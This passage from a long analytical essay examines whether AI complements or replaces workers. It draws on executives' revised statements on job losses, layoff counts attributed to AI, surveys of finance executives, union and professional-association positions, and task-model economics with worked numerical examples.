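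Suleyman changed his message within months. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that most tasks in white-collar work would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", and named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. In June he told The Verge, "I said 'tasks'", and explained that automating parts of a job does not necessarily eliminate it. He had said tasks in February, but a lawyer who heard that AI would soon do most of a lawyer's tasks could reasonably have concluded that firms would need fewer lawyers.

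Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar shift. In a remark that Gizmodo dates to 2025, he said his industry's job was to create technology "such that nobody has to program". In 2026 he complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that predictions about the end of work could scare people away from software engineering and leave the world short of engineers. He cited radiology, which forecasters a decade earlier had expected AI to take over and which now has a shortage of staff. "The job of a radiologist is patient care", he said, and reading scans is a task within it.

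Huang and Suleyman both rely on the difference between automating a task and eliminating an occupation. Radiology is a good example of this, but it doesn't establish a general rule. Radiologists stayed in demand while AI could do only part of their work and hospitals wanted more scans. The argument weakens as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, and Suleyman had forecast that it would take over most of them.

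Altman revised his forecast more directly. In a May 2026 interview for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, he said he had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to have gone by then, that his "intuitions were just off" and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). He was talking about the pace of job losses so far, which leaves open how many jobs AI will eliminate later.

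The evidence on Dario Amodei of Anthropic is weaker. Mousicos includes him among the leaders who had backed away by May 2026 but quotes nothing to support this, and wrongly describes his 2025 warning about entry-level jobs as covering all white-collar jobs. This account is not enough to conclude that he changed his mind.

According to Gizmodo, the shift happened because AI had become unpopular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half of Americans were concerned that AI would put someone in their household out of work, and NBC found that only 26% viewed AI positively. Residents were also blocking the data centers that AI companies need to grow. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that opposition was still strong in November, when 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development. The executives had already softened their message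 by then, so the vote can't have caused the change, but it suggests they had judged public opinion correctly.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, comes close to confirming this explanation. In 2025 he said it was important to "really be straight up" about which groups of workers AI might displace. In 2026 he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. He said AI companies need to do a much better job of explaining why AI will be good for people. He was talking about how to persuade the public, and the remarks Gizmodo quotes include no new evidence about jobs.

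The other explanation is that the executives looked at the data and found that their forecasts had not come true. Altman gave this reason, and it is plausible, since unemployment was low and finance chiefs surveyed by economists reported almost no job losses from AI. It doesn't fit Suleyman well, because the 12 to 18 months he gave in February 2026 will end between February and August 2027, so his forecast had not failed when he reinterpreted it in June. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

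Both explanations are probably partly right, and Altman's is the strongest case for an honest change of mind. There will be better evidence if AI starts to eliminate many more jobs, because executives who were responding to the data should then start warning people again, while those who were responding to the polls would have even more reason to be reassuring.

### AI-washing and the layoff counts

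Augmentation-washing presents automation as augmentation, whereas AI-washing presents job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. According to Bose, Altman has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway.

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. It publishes a monthly report that adds up the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employers give. Employers first gave AI as a reason in 2023. The firm's *Challenger Report* (2025) has the figures for the previous year.

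| Period | Cuts that employers attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Since 2023 employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI, about two-thirds of them in 2026. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts, and that they were tying AI to long-term plans for how people will do the work.

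The numbers vary widely from month to month. Employers blamed AI for about 1,300 cuts in October and more than 16 times as many in November. Each total depends on which large companies announce cuts that month, and an announcement can cover cuts that will take years, as Procter & Gamble's does, so the jump doesn't show that AI became much better at replacing people.

The firm also has no independent way to find out why a job was cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. The article quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, on claims of mass replacement: "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The labor data could miss some effects too, especially among young workers, but they don't depend on what companies choose to say.

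The count of job cuts attributed to AI has errors in both directions. AI-washing inflates it, but a company that fears a backlash can describe cuts caused by AI as restructuring, the most common reason employers gave in November 2025. Amazon's planners were considering this kind of caution with the word "AI". The count also leaves out jobs that companies eliminate by not replacing people who leave, so Amazon could avoid all 600,000 hires without adding to it.

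Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% while total cuts fell by 41%, but this is weaker evidence of AI-washing than some commentators suggest. More than half of the fall in the total came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% from an unusually high level in 2025. That drop had little to do with AI or with how companies describe it. The smaller total also means that AI's share would have risen in 2026 even if employers had attributed the same number of cuts to AI as the year before.

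The count therefore shows that more employers are willing to blame AI, and some of them probably mean it, but it does not show how many jobs AI has eliminated. According to Cameron, economists at Goldman Sachs concluded in their outlook for 2027 that a wave of AI-driven layoffs had not yet arrived, and they expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027.

### What executives report anonymously

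For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, and released the answers without identifying the companies. They asked how much AI had changed employment, output and costs in 2025 and how much the executives expected it to change them in 2026. Respondents chose from ranges such as "decreased somewhat (-1 to -5%)", and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

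Most of the responses came from a regular survey that two regional Federal Reserve banks run with Duke University. The team collected these responses between November 11 and December 16, 2025, according to *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, an earlier summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues. The answers predate the jump in layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2026.

The executives reported practically no effect of AI on headcount in 2025. For 2026, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% on average, and smaller companies expected a tiny increase. After weighting the answers to match the US economy, the researchers put the total expected reduction at about 502,000 jobs, or less than 0.4% of employment. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. High-skill services accounted for more than half of the expected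 reduction, and finance for another fifth.

Even the bottom of that range is well above the 142,000 cuts that employers had publicly attributed to AI by the end of November. The range is a forecast of net change, while the 142,000 is a count of announced cuts. But the gap fits the idea that companies shrink mainly by hiring less, which wouldn't appear in a layoff count. If so, AI-washing and real job losses could both be larger than people assume.

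Half of the companies wrote that AI would not replace any roles or responsibilities, while 44% named some it would replace. The executives most often said AI could replace office and administrative work, and often said it could enhance professional, technical and sales work. On average, they expected the share of their staff in routine clerical jobs to fall by about two percentage points by 2028.

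They also expected to employ more engineers, analysts and other technical staff. But the clerical jobs would disappear mostly at large companies, and the technical jobs would appear mostly at small ones, so a payroll clerk at a large bank would have to change both occupation and employer to benefit. Baslandze and colleagues conclude that much of the reallocation will happen between companies, so an executive who promises to move staff into better jobs may not have those jobs to offer.

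Executives ranked higher productivity above lower labor costs as a reason to invest in AI. This ranking is hard to interpret because executives may be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they want to cut staff. Their spending plans are more informative. Small companies expected to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026 and large ones $258, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Sums this small are unlikely to have already transformed the workforce.

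The executives also reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes they reported in revenue and employment implied a gain of about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue will probably come later. The executives may instead be overrating AI, in which case their forecasts about jobs may also be wrong, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

Baslandze and colleagues note that their modest employment effects agree with those in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of the companies reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees, who were also surveyed, expected AI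 to increase employment by 0.5%.

The people who decide how many workers to hire expect AI to reduce the number slightly, while employees expect it to increase the number slightly. The gap is small, about one percentage point. Employees may be more optimistic partly because they have been hearing about copilots and collaboration, and they may also know less about their companies' plans.

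## What unions and professional and trade associations say

Unions rarely tell their members that AI will complement them. Most instead demand that employers and governments make sure it does. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of principles from the largest federation of US unions, is typical. The federation wrote that AI should not "become a tool to jettison millions of workers from their jobs" but should "augment and improve job quality". It also asked for advance notice, income support and retraining for any workers AI displaces, but did not estimate how many there might be.

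The AFL-CIO sounds more alarmed when rallying support. In an email to supporters, it warned that AI systems can steal workers' creative work "to train AI to replace us".

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 British unions, also makes demands. In 2025, its delegates passed a motion, *AI and the future of work, including finance sector*, that includes the line "AI should enhance work – not replace it". This wasn't a prediction, since the same motion cites a projection that AI may displace one to three million private sector jobs in Britain over the coming decades.

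The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), given to a committee of MPs in July, calls a "rapid collapse" in employment unlikely and says that exposure alone doesn't predict job losses. Losses depend on whether automating one task makes the rest of the job more valuable, on how much demand grows, and on how many core tasks the job has. Truckers and warehouse workers have few core tasks, so automating one or two can remove most of the job.

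The TUC uses the word "complement" more loosely, saying that AI can complement existing staff and raise their pay "by depressing demand for new workers". Its evidence is a King's College London study in which British firms highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average, almost entirely in junior positions, while average pay rose by more than £1,300. At those firms AI complemented the people who stayed but substituted for labor overall. Cutting junior jobs also raises average pay automatically, so the £1,300 may overstate what individual workers gained.

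Unions in Ireland have changed their emphasis. In June 2023 Laura Bambrick of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions (ICTU) told a parliamentary committee that "we need to prepare for technological unemployment", according to The Irish Times (2023). The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 ICTU was warning politicians that "catastrophising" about job losses "will undermine attempts to improve job quality". The two positions are compatible, but they are very different messages to send to a government.

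New Zealand's Public Service Association said in June 2026 that it welcomed AI that makes public servants more productive, but accused the government of "sacking 8,700 workers and hoping AI fills the gap". According to PSA (2026), no country has evidence that AI can replace public sector workers on that scale. This claim is about the evidence so far, and it gets weaker as AI improves. Sandra Grey, president of the New Zealand Council of Trade Unions, said in the council's *Workers must be at the centre of all AI policy* (2026) that the right tools can improve job satisfaction if employers involve their workers, but that many firms are forcing AI on people and making large-scale redundancies.

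McNamara (2026) reports in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* that 51.3% of Australian Services Union members surveyed thought AI would significantly change their role within three years, up from 39.9% in 2025. Almost half ranked fear of replacement among their top three concerns, and only about a third reported any consultation about AI. Members who answer a union survey about AI may be more worried than other workers, but the low rate of consultation helps explain why unions ask first to be consulted.

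### Unions that bargain against replacement

Some unions see automation as a threat to their members' jobs. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The six-year contract that followed keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, backed California bills to require a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024.

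Dockworkers and drivers have the kind of job the TUC describes as having few core tasks. A driver has much less left to do when the truck drives itself than an office manager has when a program drafts the letters, so drivers have little to gain from talk of augmentation.

Writers and actors have more varied jobs, but studios could use their past work to replace them. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated. Writers may still choose to use AI as a complement if the studio agrees. According to the TUC, 99.6% of British performers who voted in a ballot said they would refuse digital scanning on set, which could let a producer reuse an actor's likeness without hiring the actor.

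### What one union would put in an agreement

The Public and Commercial Services union (PCS) represents British civil servants. In early 2024 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said the government should embrace AI "to drive the numbers down" in the civil service. Fran Heathcote, the union's general secretary, replied that PCS wanted AI "to enhance jobs and not to degrade them". Laidlaw (2026), the union's president, used similar language in *The challenge of AI*, writing that technology "should enhance jobs, not eliminate them".

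PCS has also set out what this would require, in a model agreement (PCS, 2024) and in terms it proposed in April 2026 to the Cabinet Office, which manages the civil service. The table lists the proposed terms as described in Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI* (2026).

| Clause | What PCS asks for |
|---|---|
| Notice | Departments disclose every AI system they already use. Before a new project, they give unions assessments of its effects on jobs, equality, privacy, and health and safety. |
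| Consent | Departments introduce or redesign AI systems only after unions agree. A stop clause allows a pause in deployment. |
| Limits on use | AI does not make decisions about staff, monitor them or write reports without human oversight, and does not impersonate a human. |
| Jobs | No job losses, redundancies or downgrades as a result of AI. |
| Retraining | Departments prepare redeployment and training plans before a rollout and help staff learn new skills as their roles change. |
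| Share of the gains | Higher productivity leads to better pay, shorter hours or both, possibly including a four-day week. |
| Review | Regular reviews of AI systems, with no change to existing agreements unless unions consent. |

The consent clause is the strongest because it would give unions a veto. The jobs clause is weaker than it looks because it covers only losses "as a result of AI". A department that wants fewer staff would have reason to blame its budget, whereas some companies have reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to impress investors. The job impact assessment would help, since it would record the expected effect on staffing before the system arrives. It is also unclear whether "job losses" would include posts that a department leaves empty when someone retires.

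The clause on sharing gains could do more to protect employment. Suppose 100 people work five days a week and AI lets them get through 25% more work per day. The same work then takes 400 days of labor a week instead of 500. The department can employ 80 people for five days or keep all 100 for four days. If it keeps all 100 on the same weekly pay, nobody loses a job, but the department saves nothing and the public gets no extra service. The employer then has no reason to buy the software unless the two sides split the gain, which is probably why this clause would be hard to win.

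In its reply, the Cabinet Office said that AI was already saving civil servants time on administrative tasks. It promised training but didn't offer to protect jobs. The union agrees that AI can help civil servants, but it wants guaranteed protections. Civil servants did not yet have these in August 2026, when Laidlaw was still seeking national negotiations.

### Professions and industries

Professional associations represent people who sell their expertise, and some can influence the rules on who may sell it. The American Medical Association prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence", a term that protects doctors' authority by presenting AI as an assistant. The association also wants to limit doctors' legal liability when they use AI. AI complements doctors partly because of licensing laws, under which a patient in most cases still needs a doctor to sign a prescription or approve an operation.

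Lawyers have similar protection, but AI can reduce what they earn from hourly billing. The American Bar Association said in its 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, including time checking the AI's work. A lawyer who drafts a document in 15 minutes instead of three hours therefore earns less from it. Lawyers can maintain their incomes only if clients ask for much more legal work or accept higher hourly rates.

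Translators and illustrators usually need no license, so a client can use AI software instead. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British association of writers, illustrators and translators, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The TUC cites a more recent survey of 10,000 creative workers in which 32% of illustrators said they had lost commissions or had projects canceled because of generative AI. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares may be lower. Even so, associations for these workers have little reason to talk about augmentation. The head of Visual Artists Ireland told an Irish parliamentary committee that generative AI was adding to the pressure on artists who already face "considerable financial uncertainty", according to The Irish Times' *Irish artists raise concerns over ‘industrial extraction’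 of work to train AI* (2026).

The CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff, welcomed the government's plan for AI in public services. "Used well, AI can enhance jobs", its adviser Hayfa Mohdzaini said in a statement. The CIPD's members would run much of the retraining and redeployment that AI requires, but they also do a lot of administrative work that AI could take over.

Technology industry bodies tend to be more reassuring. Trinity College Dublin announced research for a training network in Ireland's technology sector under the headline *AI is reshaping workplace, not replacing jobs, new research finds*. Taha Yasseri, the lead researcher, more cautiously said that AI's effect is "currently" best understood as changing tasks and workflows rather than causing "immediate large-scale job displacement". The headline omits both qualifications, so readers could easily mistake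 a description of the present for a forecast.

Ibec, Ireland's main employers' federation, has warned against a "mania" for using AI to cut costs. Its chief executive, Danny McCoy, asked employers whether they were "replacing a dependency on your employees with a dependency on AI", according to The Irish Times' *‘Mania’ for adopting AI to cut costs poses long-term risks* (2026). He was concerned that profits could flow to the technology giants. Ibec's members mostly buy AI, and a company that has dismissed its experienced staff is in a weak position when its supplier raises prices.

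### Reassurance or alarm

A union has to decide how strongly to warn about AI's effect on jobs. If it says AI will mostly help workers, employers can ask why anyone needs a veto or a job guarantee, but governments may prefer to plan without the union if it predicts mass unemployment.

One union argument for restraint on AI is that workers are not being consulted. Ireland's health service took input from 30 organizations on its AI strategy, but none represented workers, according to Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the Fórsa union, in The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). Callinan said the union was not "in outright opposition to" AI. Consulting unions can also prevent mistakes. Cantwell-Corn's *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy* describes a payment system that Britain's Legal Aid Agency introduced without consulting its case workers.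 The system assessed 19% of claims wrongly, compared with 3% for the staff, and a representative of the PCS union helped expose the problem.

ICTU's point about job quality is also a good one. Surveillance, faster work and unfair automated decisions are already problems in some workplaces, and a debate about whether jobs will exist in ten years can draw attention away from them. Workers who think replacement is inevitable may also see little point in bargaining. A union that predicts a collapse in jobs that doesn't happen will find it harder to get people to listen next time.

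The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026) says that weak adoption and growing public concern about AI have "given us leverage". The British government has since made "pro-worker AI" a theme of its plans, and unions have joined several official bodies on AI. But Labour's promised AI bill has not appeared, so this influence has brought unions few new legal rights.

Union statements in favor of AI can also help employers. The union Community, which proposed the 2025 motion that AI should enhance work, took part in a pilot of Google's AI tools. In Google's *Community Union is bringing AI’s benefits to the nation’s workers*, its general secretary, Roy Rickhuss, writes that Community believes strongly in AI's potential to make jobs more efficient, flexible and rewarding. He may well be right, but the article also gives Google a union leader's endorsement on its own website. The FDA, a union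 for senior British civil servants, has reported that its members see significant opportunities in AI. But in July 2026 Newman (2026), in *Technology cannot replace trust*, objected on the union's behalf to an "AI-enabled" restructuring at the Department for Business and Trade, and warned against using technology "to quietly remove expertise, capacity and jobs".

Union members may not believe reassurance about AI. At a PCS conference, a delegate said of the government, "I think they want to replace us with AI", according to Morning Star's *Labour’s AI plan will replace civil servants, PCS conference hears*. Unions also have reason to speak up early, because a strike loses much of its force once software can do the strikers' work. A union that waits for clear evidence of replacement may have fewer members and less power by then.

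Unions would probably do best to say that AI could help workers but could also eliminate jobs, and to name the protections they want in either case. The TUC mostly does this, but its proposals fit gradual change better than transformative automation, because it asks for bargaining rights and training now and leaves stronger social security for "the longer term". Collective agreements also cover only some workers, and only about 6% of private sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

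Unions can also pressure employers without predicting how AI will affect jobs. The PCS branch at Britain's energy department asked members to give up their Microsoft Copilot licenses because the department would not negotiate safeguards, according to Notes from Below's *The Whitehall Worker*. This tactic has some force because a government that wants rapid adoption needs its staff to cooperate, but it would have much less against AI that did the work without anyone using it.

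## What economic theory requires for the claim to hold

The task model, a standard tool in research on automation, includes all the conditions under which the TUC expects AI to cost jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed its best-known version since 2018. The model shows what would have to be true for AI to complement workers, but it doesn't settle whether AI will.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

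Economists used to model new technology mostly as something that makes skilled or unskilled workers more productive at everything they do. In the task model, firms divide production into tasks and give each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses smartphones as an example. The tasks include design, chip and screen production, assembly, quality checks, shipping and marketing. Craft workers, low-skilled workers or robots could do the assembly. A job is a bundle of such tasks, so a machine can take over part of a job without taking over the whole job.

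Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, people do 60 of them, and buyers spend the same share of their money on each (the numbers are invented). People then earn 60% of all income. When technology changes a little, total wages change by roughly

Δ(WL)/WL ≈ ΔY/Y − a/n + b/n

Here W is the wage, L is the number of workers, Y is output, n is the share of tasks that people do (0.6 in this case), a is the share of tasks that machines take over, and b is the share of new tasks that people start doing. In words, the change in total wages equals the productivity effect minus the displacement effect plus the reinstatement effect. The full model also allows for spending to shift between tasks and industries.

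If AI takes over one of the 60 tasks, workers lose 1/60 of their wages, or about 1.7%, to displacement. But the task now costs less, so output rises and buyers spend more on the 59 tasks that people still do. If AI does the task at half the cost of a worker, output rises by about 0.7%, and total wages fall by about 1%. Workers break even only if AI does the task for a little under a fifth of what they cost. AI that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces is therefore worse for wages than AI that is far cheaper.

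Reinstatement is the most reliable of the three effects for workers. According to *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), new tasks that suit people always raise both the demand for labor and labor's share of income. The paper attributes the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

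Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo tested the model on 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and gender, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more tasks through new kinds of work, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks together explain 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. Because these results compare groups, they leave out any productivity gain that raised everyone's pay and can't show whether workers as a whole were better off.

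New tasks can also help workers as a whole without helping those who lost their jobs. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, and wages recovered only later, as railways, new industries and clerical work grew. In their 2026 paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980 automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education.

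### The easy part or the expert part

AI's effect on workers depends on which tasks it removes, not only how many. *Expertise*, a 2025 working paper by the MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, develops this point. A tax preparer, for example, types in figures from receipts and then judges which deductions the law allows. If software takes over the typing, the remaining job is all judgment. Fewer people are qualified to do it, and those who are can charge more. If software takes over the judgment, almost anyone can do what remains, so pay falls, even if firms hire more people.

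Pay and employment can therefore move in opposite directions, and whether AI "complements" the occupation depends on which one is meant. Ride-hailing apps, which removed the need to know a city's streets, created many jobs but were bad for most existing drivers. According to the pro-worker paper, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. (The paper's main text puts the rise in employment at around 60%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

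The same task can be the expert part of one person's job and the easy part of another's. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis applies this idea to age. A new graduate's main asset is textbook knowledge. Senior colleagues have that too, but employers pay them mainly for judgment gained from experience. If AI supplies the textbook knowledge, it substitutes for the graduate and complements the senior colleague, which is consistent with the payroll evidence on young workers. Firms that stop hiring graduates save money now but will eventually run short of experienced staff.

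### When more automation first creates jobs and then destroys them

The formula above describes small changes. To see what happens as AI takes over more and more of the same work, consider a product that takes one unit of labor to make and sells for 1. AI then takes over some of the work and leaves people a share s. It costs k for each unit of labor it replaces. If wages stay the same and the company passes on all its savings to customers, then

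price = s + k(1 − s)

employment = s × price^(−ε)

where ε is the demand elasticity and employment is relative to the starting level. The factor s is the displacement effect, and the other factor is the productivity effect, since customers buy more when the price falls. The example has no new tasks. The table assumes that AI costs a fifth as much as a worker (k = 0.2).

| Share of work left to people (s) | Price | Units sold, elasticity 2 | Employment, elasticity 2 | Employment, elasticity 0.5 |
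|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.2 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 6.3 | 1.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.4 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |

With a demand elasticity of 2, employment grows until AI does three-quarters of the work, then falls. It returns to its starting level when AI does about 94% of the work and reaches zero when AI does all of it. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls with every increase in AI's share of the work.

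In general, employment rises at first only if ε is greater than 1/(1 − k), which is 1.25 here, and it peaks when s = k/[(1 − k)(ε − 1)]. Cheaper AI makes the peak later and higher. If AI were free and ε were 2, employment would be 1/s times its original level, so it would keep rising as long as people did any of the work. A company would need 20 times as many workers as before when AI did 95% of the work, and none when AI did 100%.

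Someone who studied this industry when AI did 40% or even 75% of the work would find that employment had risen and would be right to call AI a complement. A few years later, the same technology would be a substitute, and good employment figures don't show how close that turning point is. Jensen Huang's example of radiologists fits only the early part of the table.

The example is optimistic in some ways. Few companies could sell six times as much, and demand usually becomes less elastic once people have enough of a product. If the company kept the savings as profit, the price would stay at 1 and employment would equal s. The example also covers only one industry. With an elasticity of 2, customers spend 2.5 times as much on this product when s is 0.25, and some of that money would otherwise have gone to other industries. With an elasticity of 0.5, they spend 37% less on it, which leaves them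 money for other things and might create jobs elsewhere. So we can't add up results like these across industries to get a national total.

### Which technologies are pro-worker?

If some technologies help workers more than others, governments could try to encourage the more helpful ones. The pro-worker paper by Acemoglu and colleagues is the most developed case for this. Its five classes of technology are listed below with examples.

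| Class | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Up or down, because higher output can lower prices | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down, for the same reason | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
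| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics and occupancy sensors, which electricians had to learn to install | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oxygen sensor that lets a medical technician do what once took a blood draw and a lab | Up for newcomers, possibly down for existing experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |

Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show how much AI's effect on workers depends on its design. The first tells an untrained person which screws to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps certified mechanics diagnose rarer faults, but also lets juniors compete with seniors. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to displace. A company could truthfully advertise all three as AI that augments mechanics, in the everyday sense of the word. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo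 object to "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for this reason, since a tool that makes people faster at their current tasks can lower their pay when demand is inelastic.

The classes are harder to apply to real products. One of the paper's examples is Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. They guess that the difference between the two is "intention rather than technology". An employer could buy the assistant to support its cleaners and later use it to monitor them, which makes it difficult for a government to subsidize only the supportive use.

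The evidence that these tools raise pay is also thin. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians reportedly halves the time engineers need for a maintenance report, but nobody has data on its effect on wages. A voice chatbot for food couriers with hearing impairments in China is better documented. It closed the gap in customer reviews between them and other couriers. But calling a customer isn't a new task, so by the paper's definitions the chatbot seems closer to expertise-leveling than to the class it calls unambiguously pro-worker.

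### Why the market might automate too much

Employers should want tools that make their staff more valuable, so Acemoglu and colleagues need to explain why the market doesn't supply enough of them. They think the incentives are wrong for both buyers and developers.

Some firms automate to weaken a union. Others have staff who earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm can't do without them, and automating those jobs moves the extra pay to shareholders. Such a firm can gain from a machine that lowers its total output, as long as the owners' share rises enough to outweigh the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms target such tasks for automation. The US tax code adds to the problem by taxing employment more heavily than investment in software.

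Developers build what these buyers want, and they already have the skills and sales teams to do it. Start-ups follow because they hope to sell to the large AI companies or be bought by them. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology, meaning the AI field's long-standing goal of building machines that outdo people at everything.

Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, whose title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson argued that when AI imitates people, it becomes a better substitute for them, and workers lose the bargaining power that comes from being necessary. They then depend on whoever controls the machines and can't change that, which is the trap. If AI instead does things people can't do, workers remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains. He also thought imitation creates less value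 in the long run. For example, machines that did every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks a lot of leisure but no modern medicine. He thought technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate.

The bargaining argument is strong, and it covers how pay is negotiated, which the task model mostly leaves out because its standard version assumes that workers earn what they add to output. But an AI that does what people can't do today might also do what they can, unless it is bad at those tasks or someone prevents it from doing them.

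The pro-worker paper proposes nine policies to shift these incentives, including equal taxes on labor and software, tougher antitrust enforcement, legal protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI, looser licensing rules, and a larger voice for workers. Health care and education are the most promising targets because governments already pay for much of both. US public insurance covers about 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending, so it could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

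There are several reasons to doubt that steering would work:

- The market failure may be smaller than the paper suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist and call their reading of the market informal. They accept that pro-worker tools may simply be less profitable, or not feasible.
- Governments may choose badly. Public money can protect weak ideas from competition, and the paper doubts that American politics could tolerate the many failures that a competitive subsidy program would produce.
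- Automating one person's work can help somebody else. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in a 2023 reply to Brynjolfsson, *The Turing Transformation*, that AI which takes over a scarce skill can open good jobs to many people who lack it. They would judge AI by its effects on workers and not by whether its designers set out to copy people. Ride-hailing is a fair example of what they mean, although its effect on drivers' pay shows the cost.
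- Automation also makes things cheaper, and workers are customers too.

The case for steering also depends on how good AI gets. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement because it makes mistakes, and an unreliable AI can still be useful as an assistant but not as an autonomous system. They made that judgment in early 2026, when they considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, a distant goal. Their argument becomes less convincing as AI makes fewer mistakes. They reasonably reply that it would be foolish to treat AGI as certain and that policymakers should prepare for several futures, but this means steering is a policy for the futures in which people are still better than AI at something important.

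### When machines can do nearly everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend the task model to the remaining scenarios. They break work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in an occupational database and rank the pieces by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder pieces. Producing anything takes all the pieces, and more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below one.

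At first, automation raises wages. Machines produce plenty of the automated pieces, so the human ones become the bottleneck, and people earn more for doing them. As automation continues, workers crowd into fewer remaining pieces and wages begin to fall. Eventually so few pieces need a person that some people have to work alongside machines on the automated ones. From then on a worker earns only what an equivalent amount of capital earns. For a fixed stock of capital K and labor L, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

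K/(K + L)

The threshold is 50% when there are equal amounts of capital and labor, and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labor. The fall in wages is steep. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, wages rise until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

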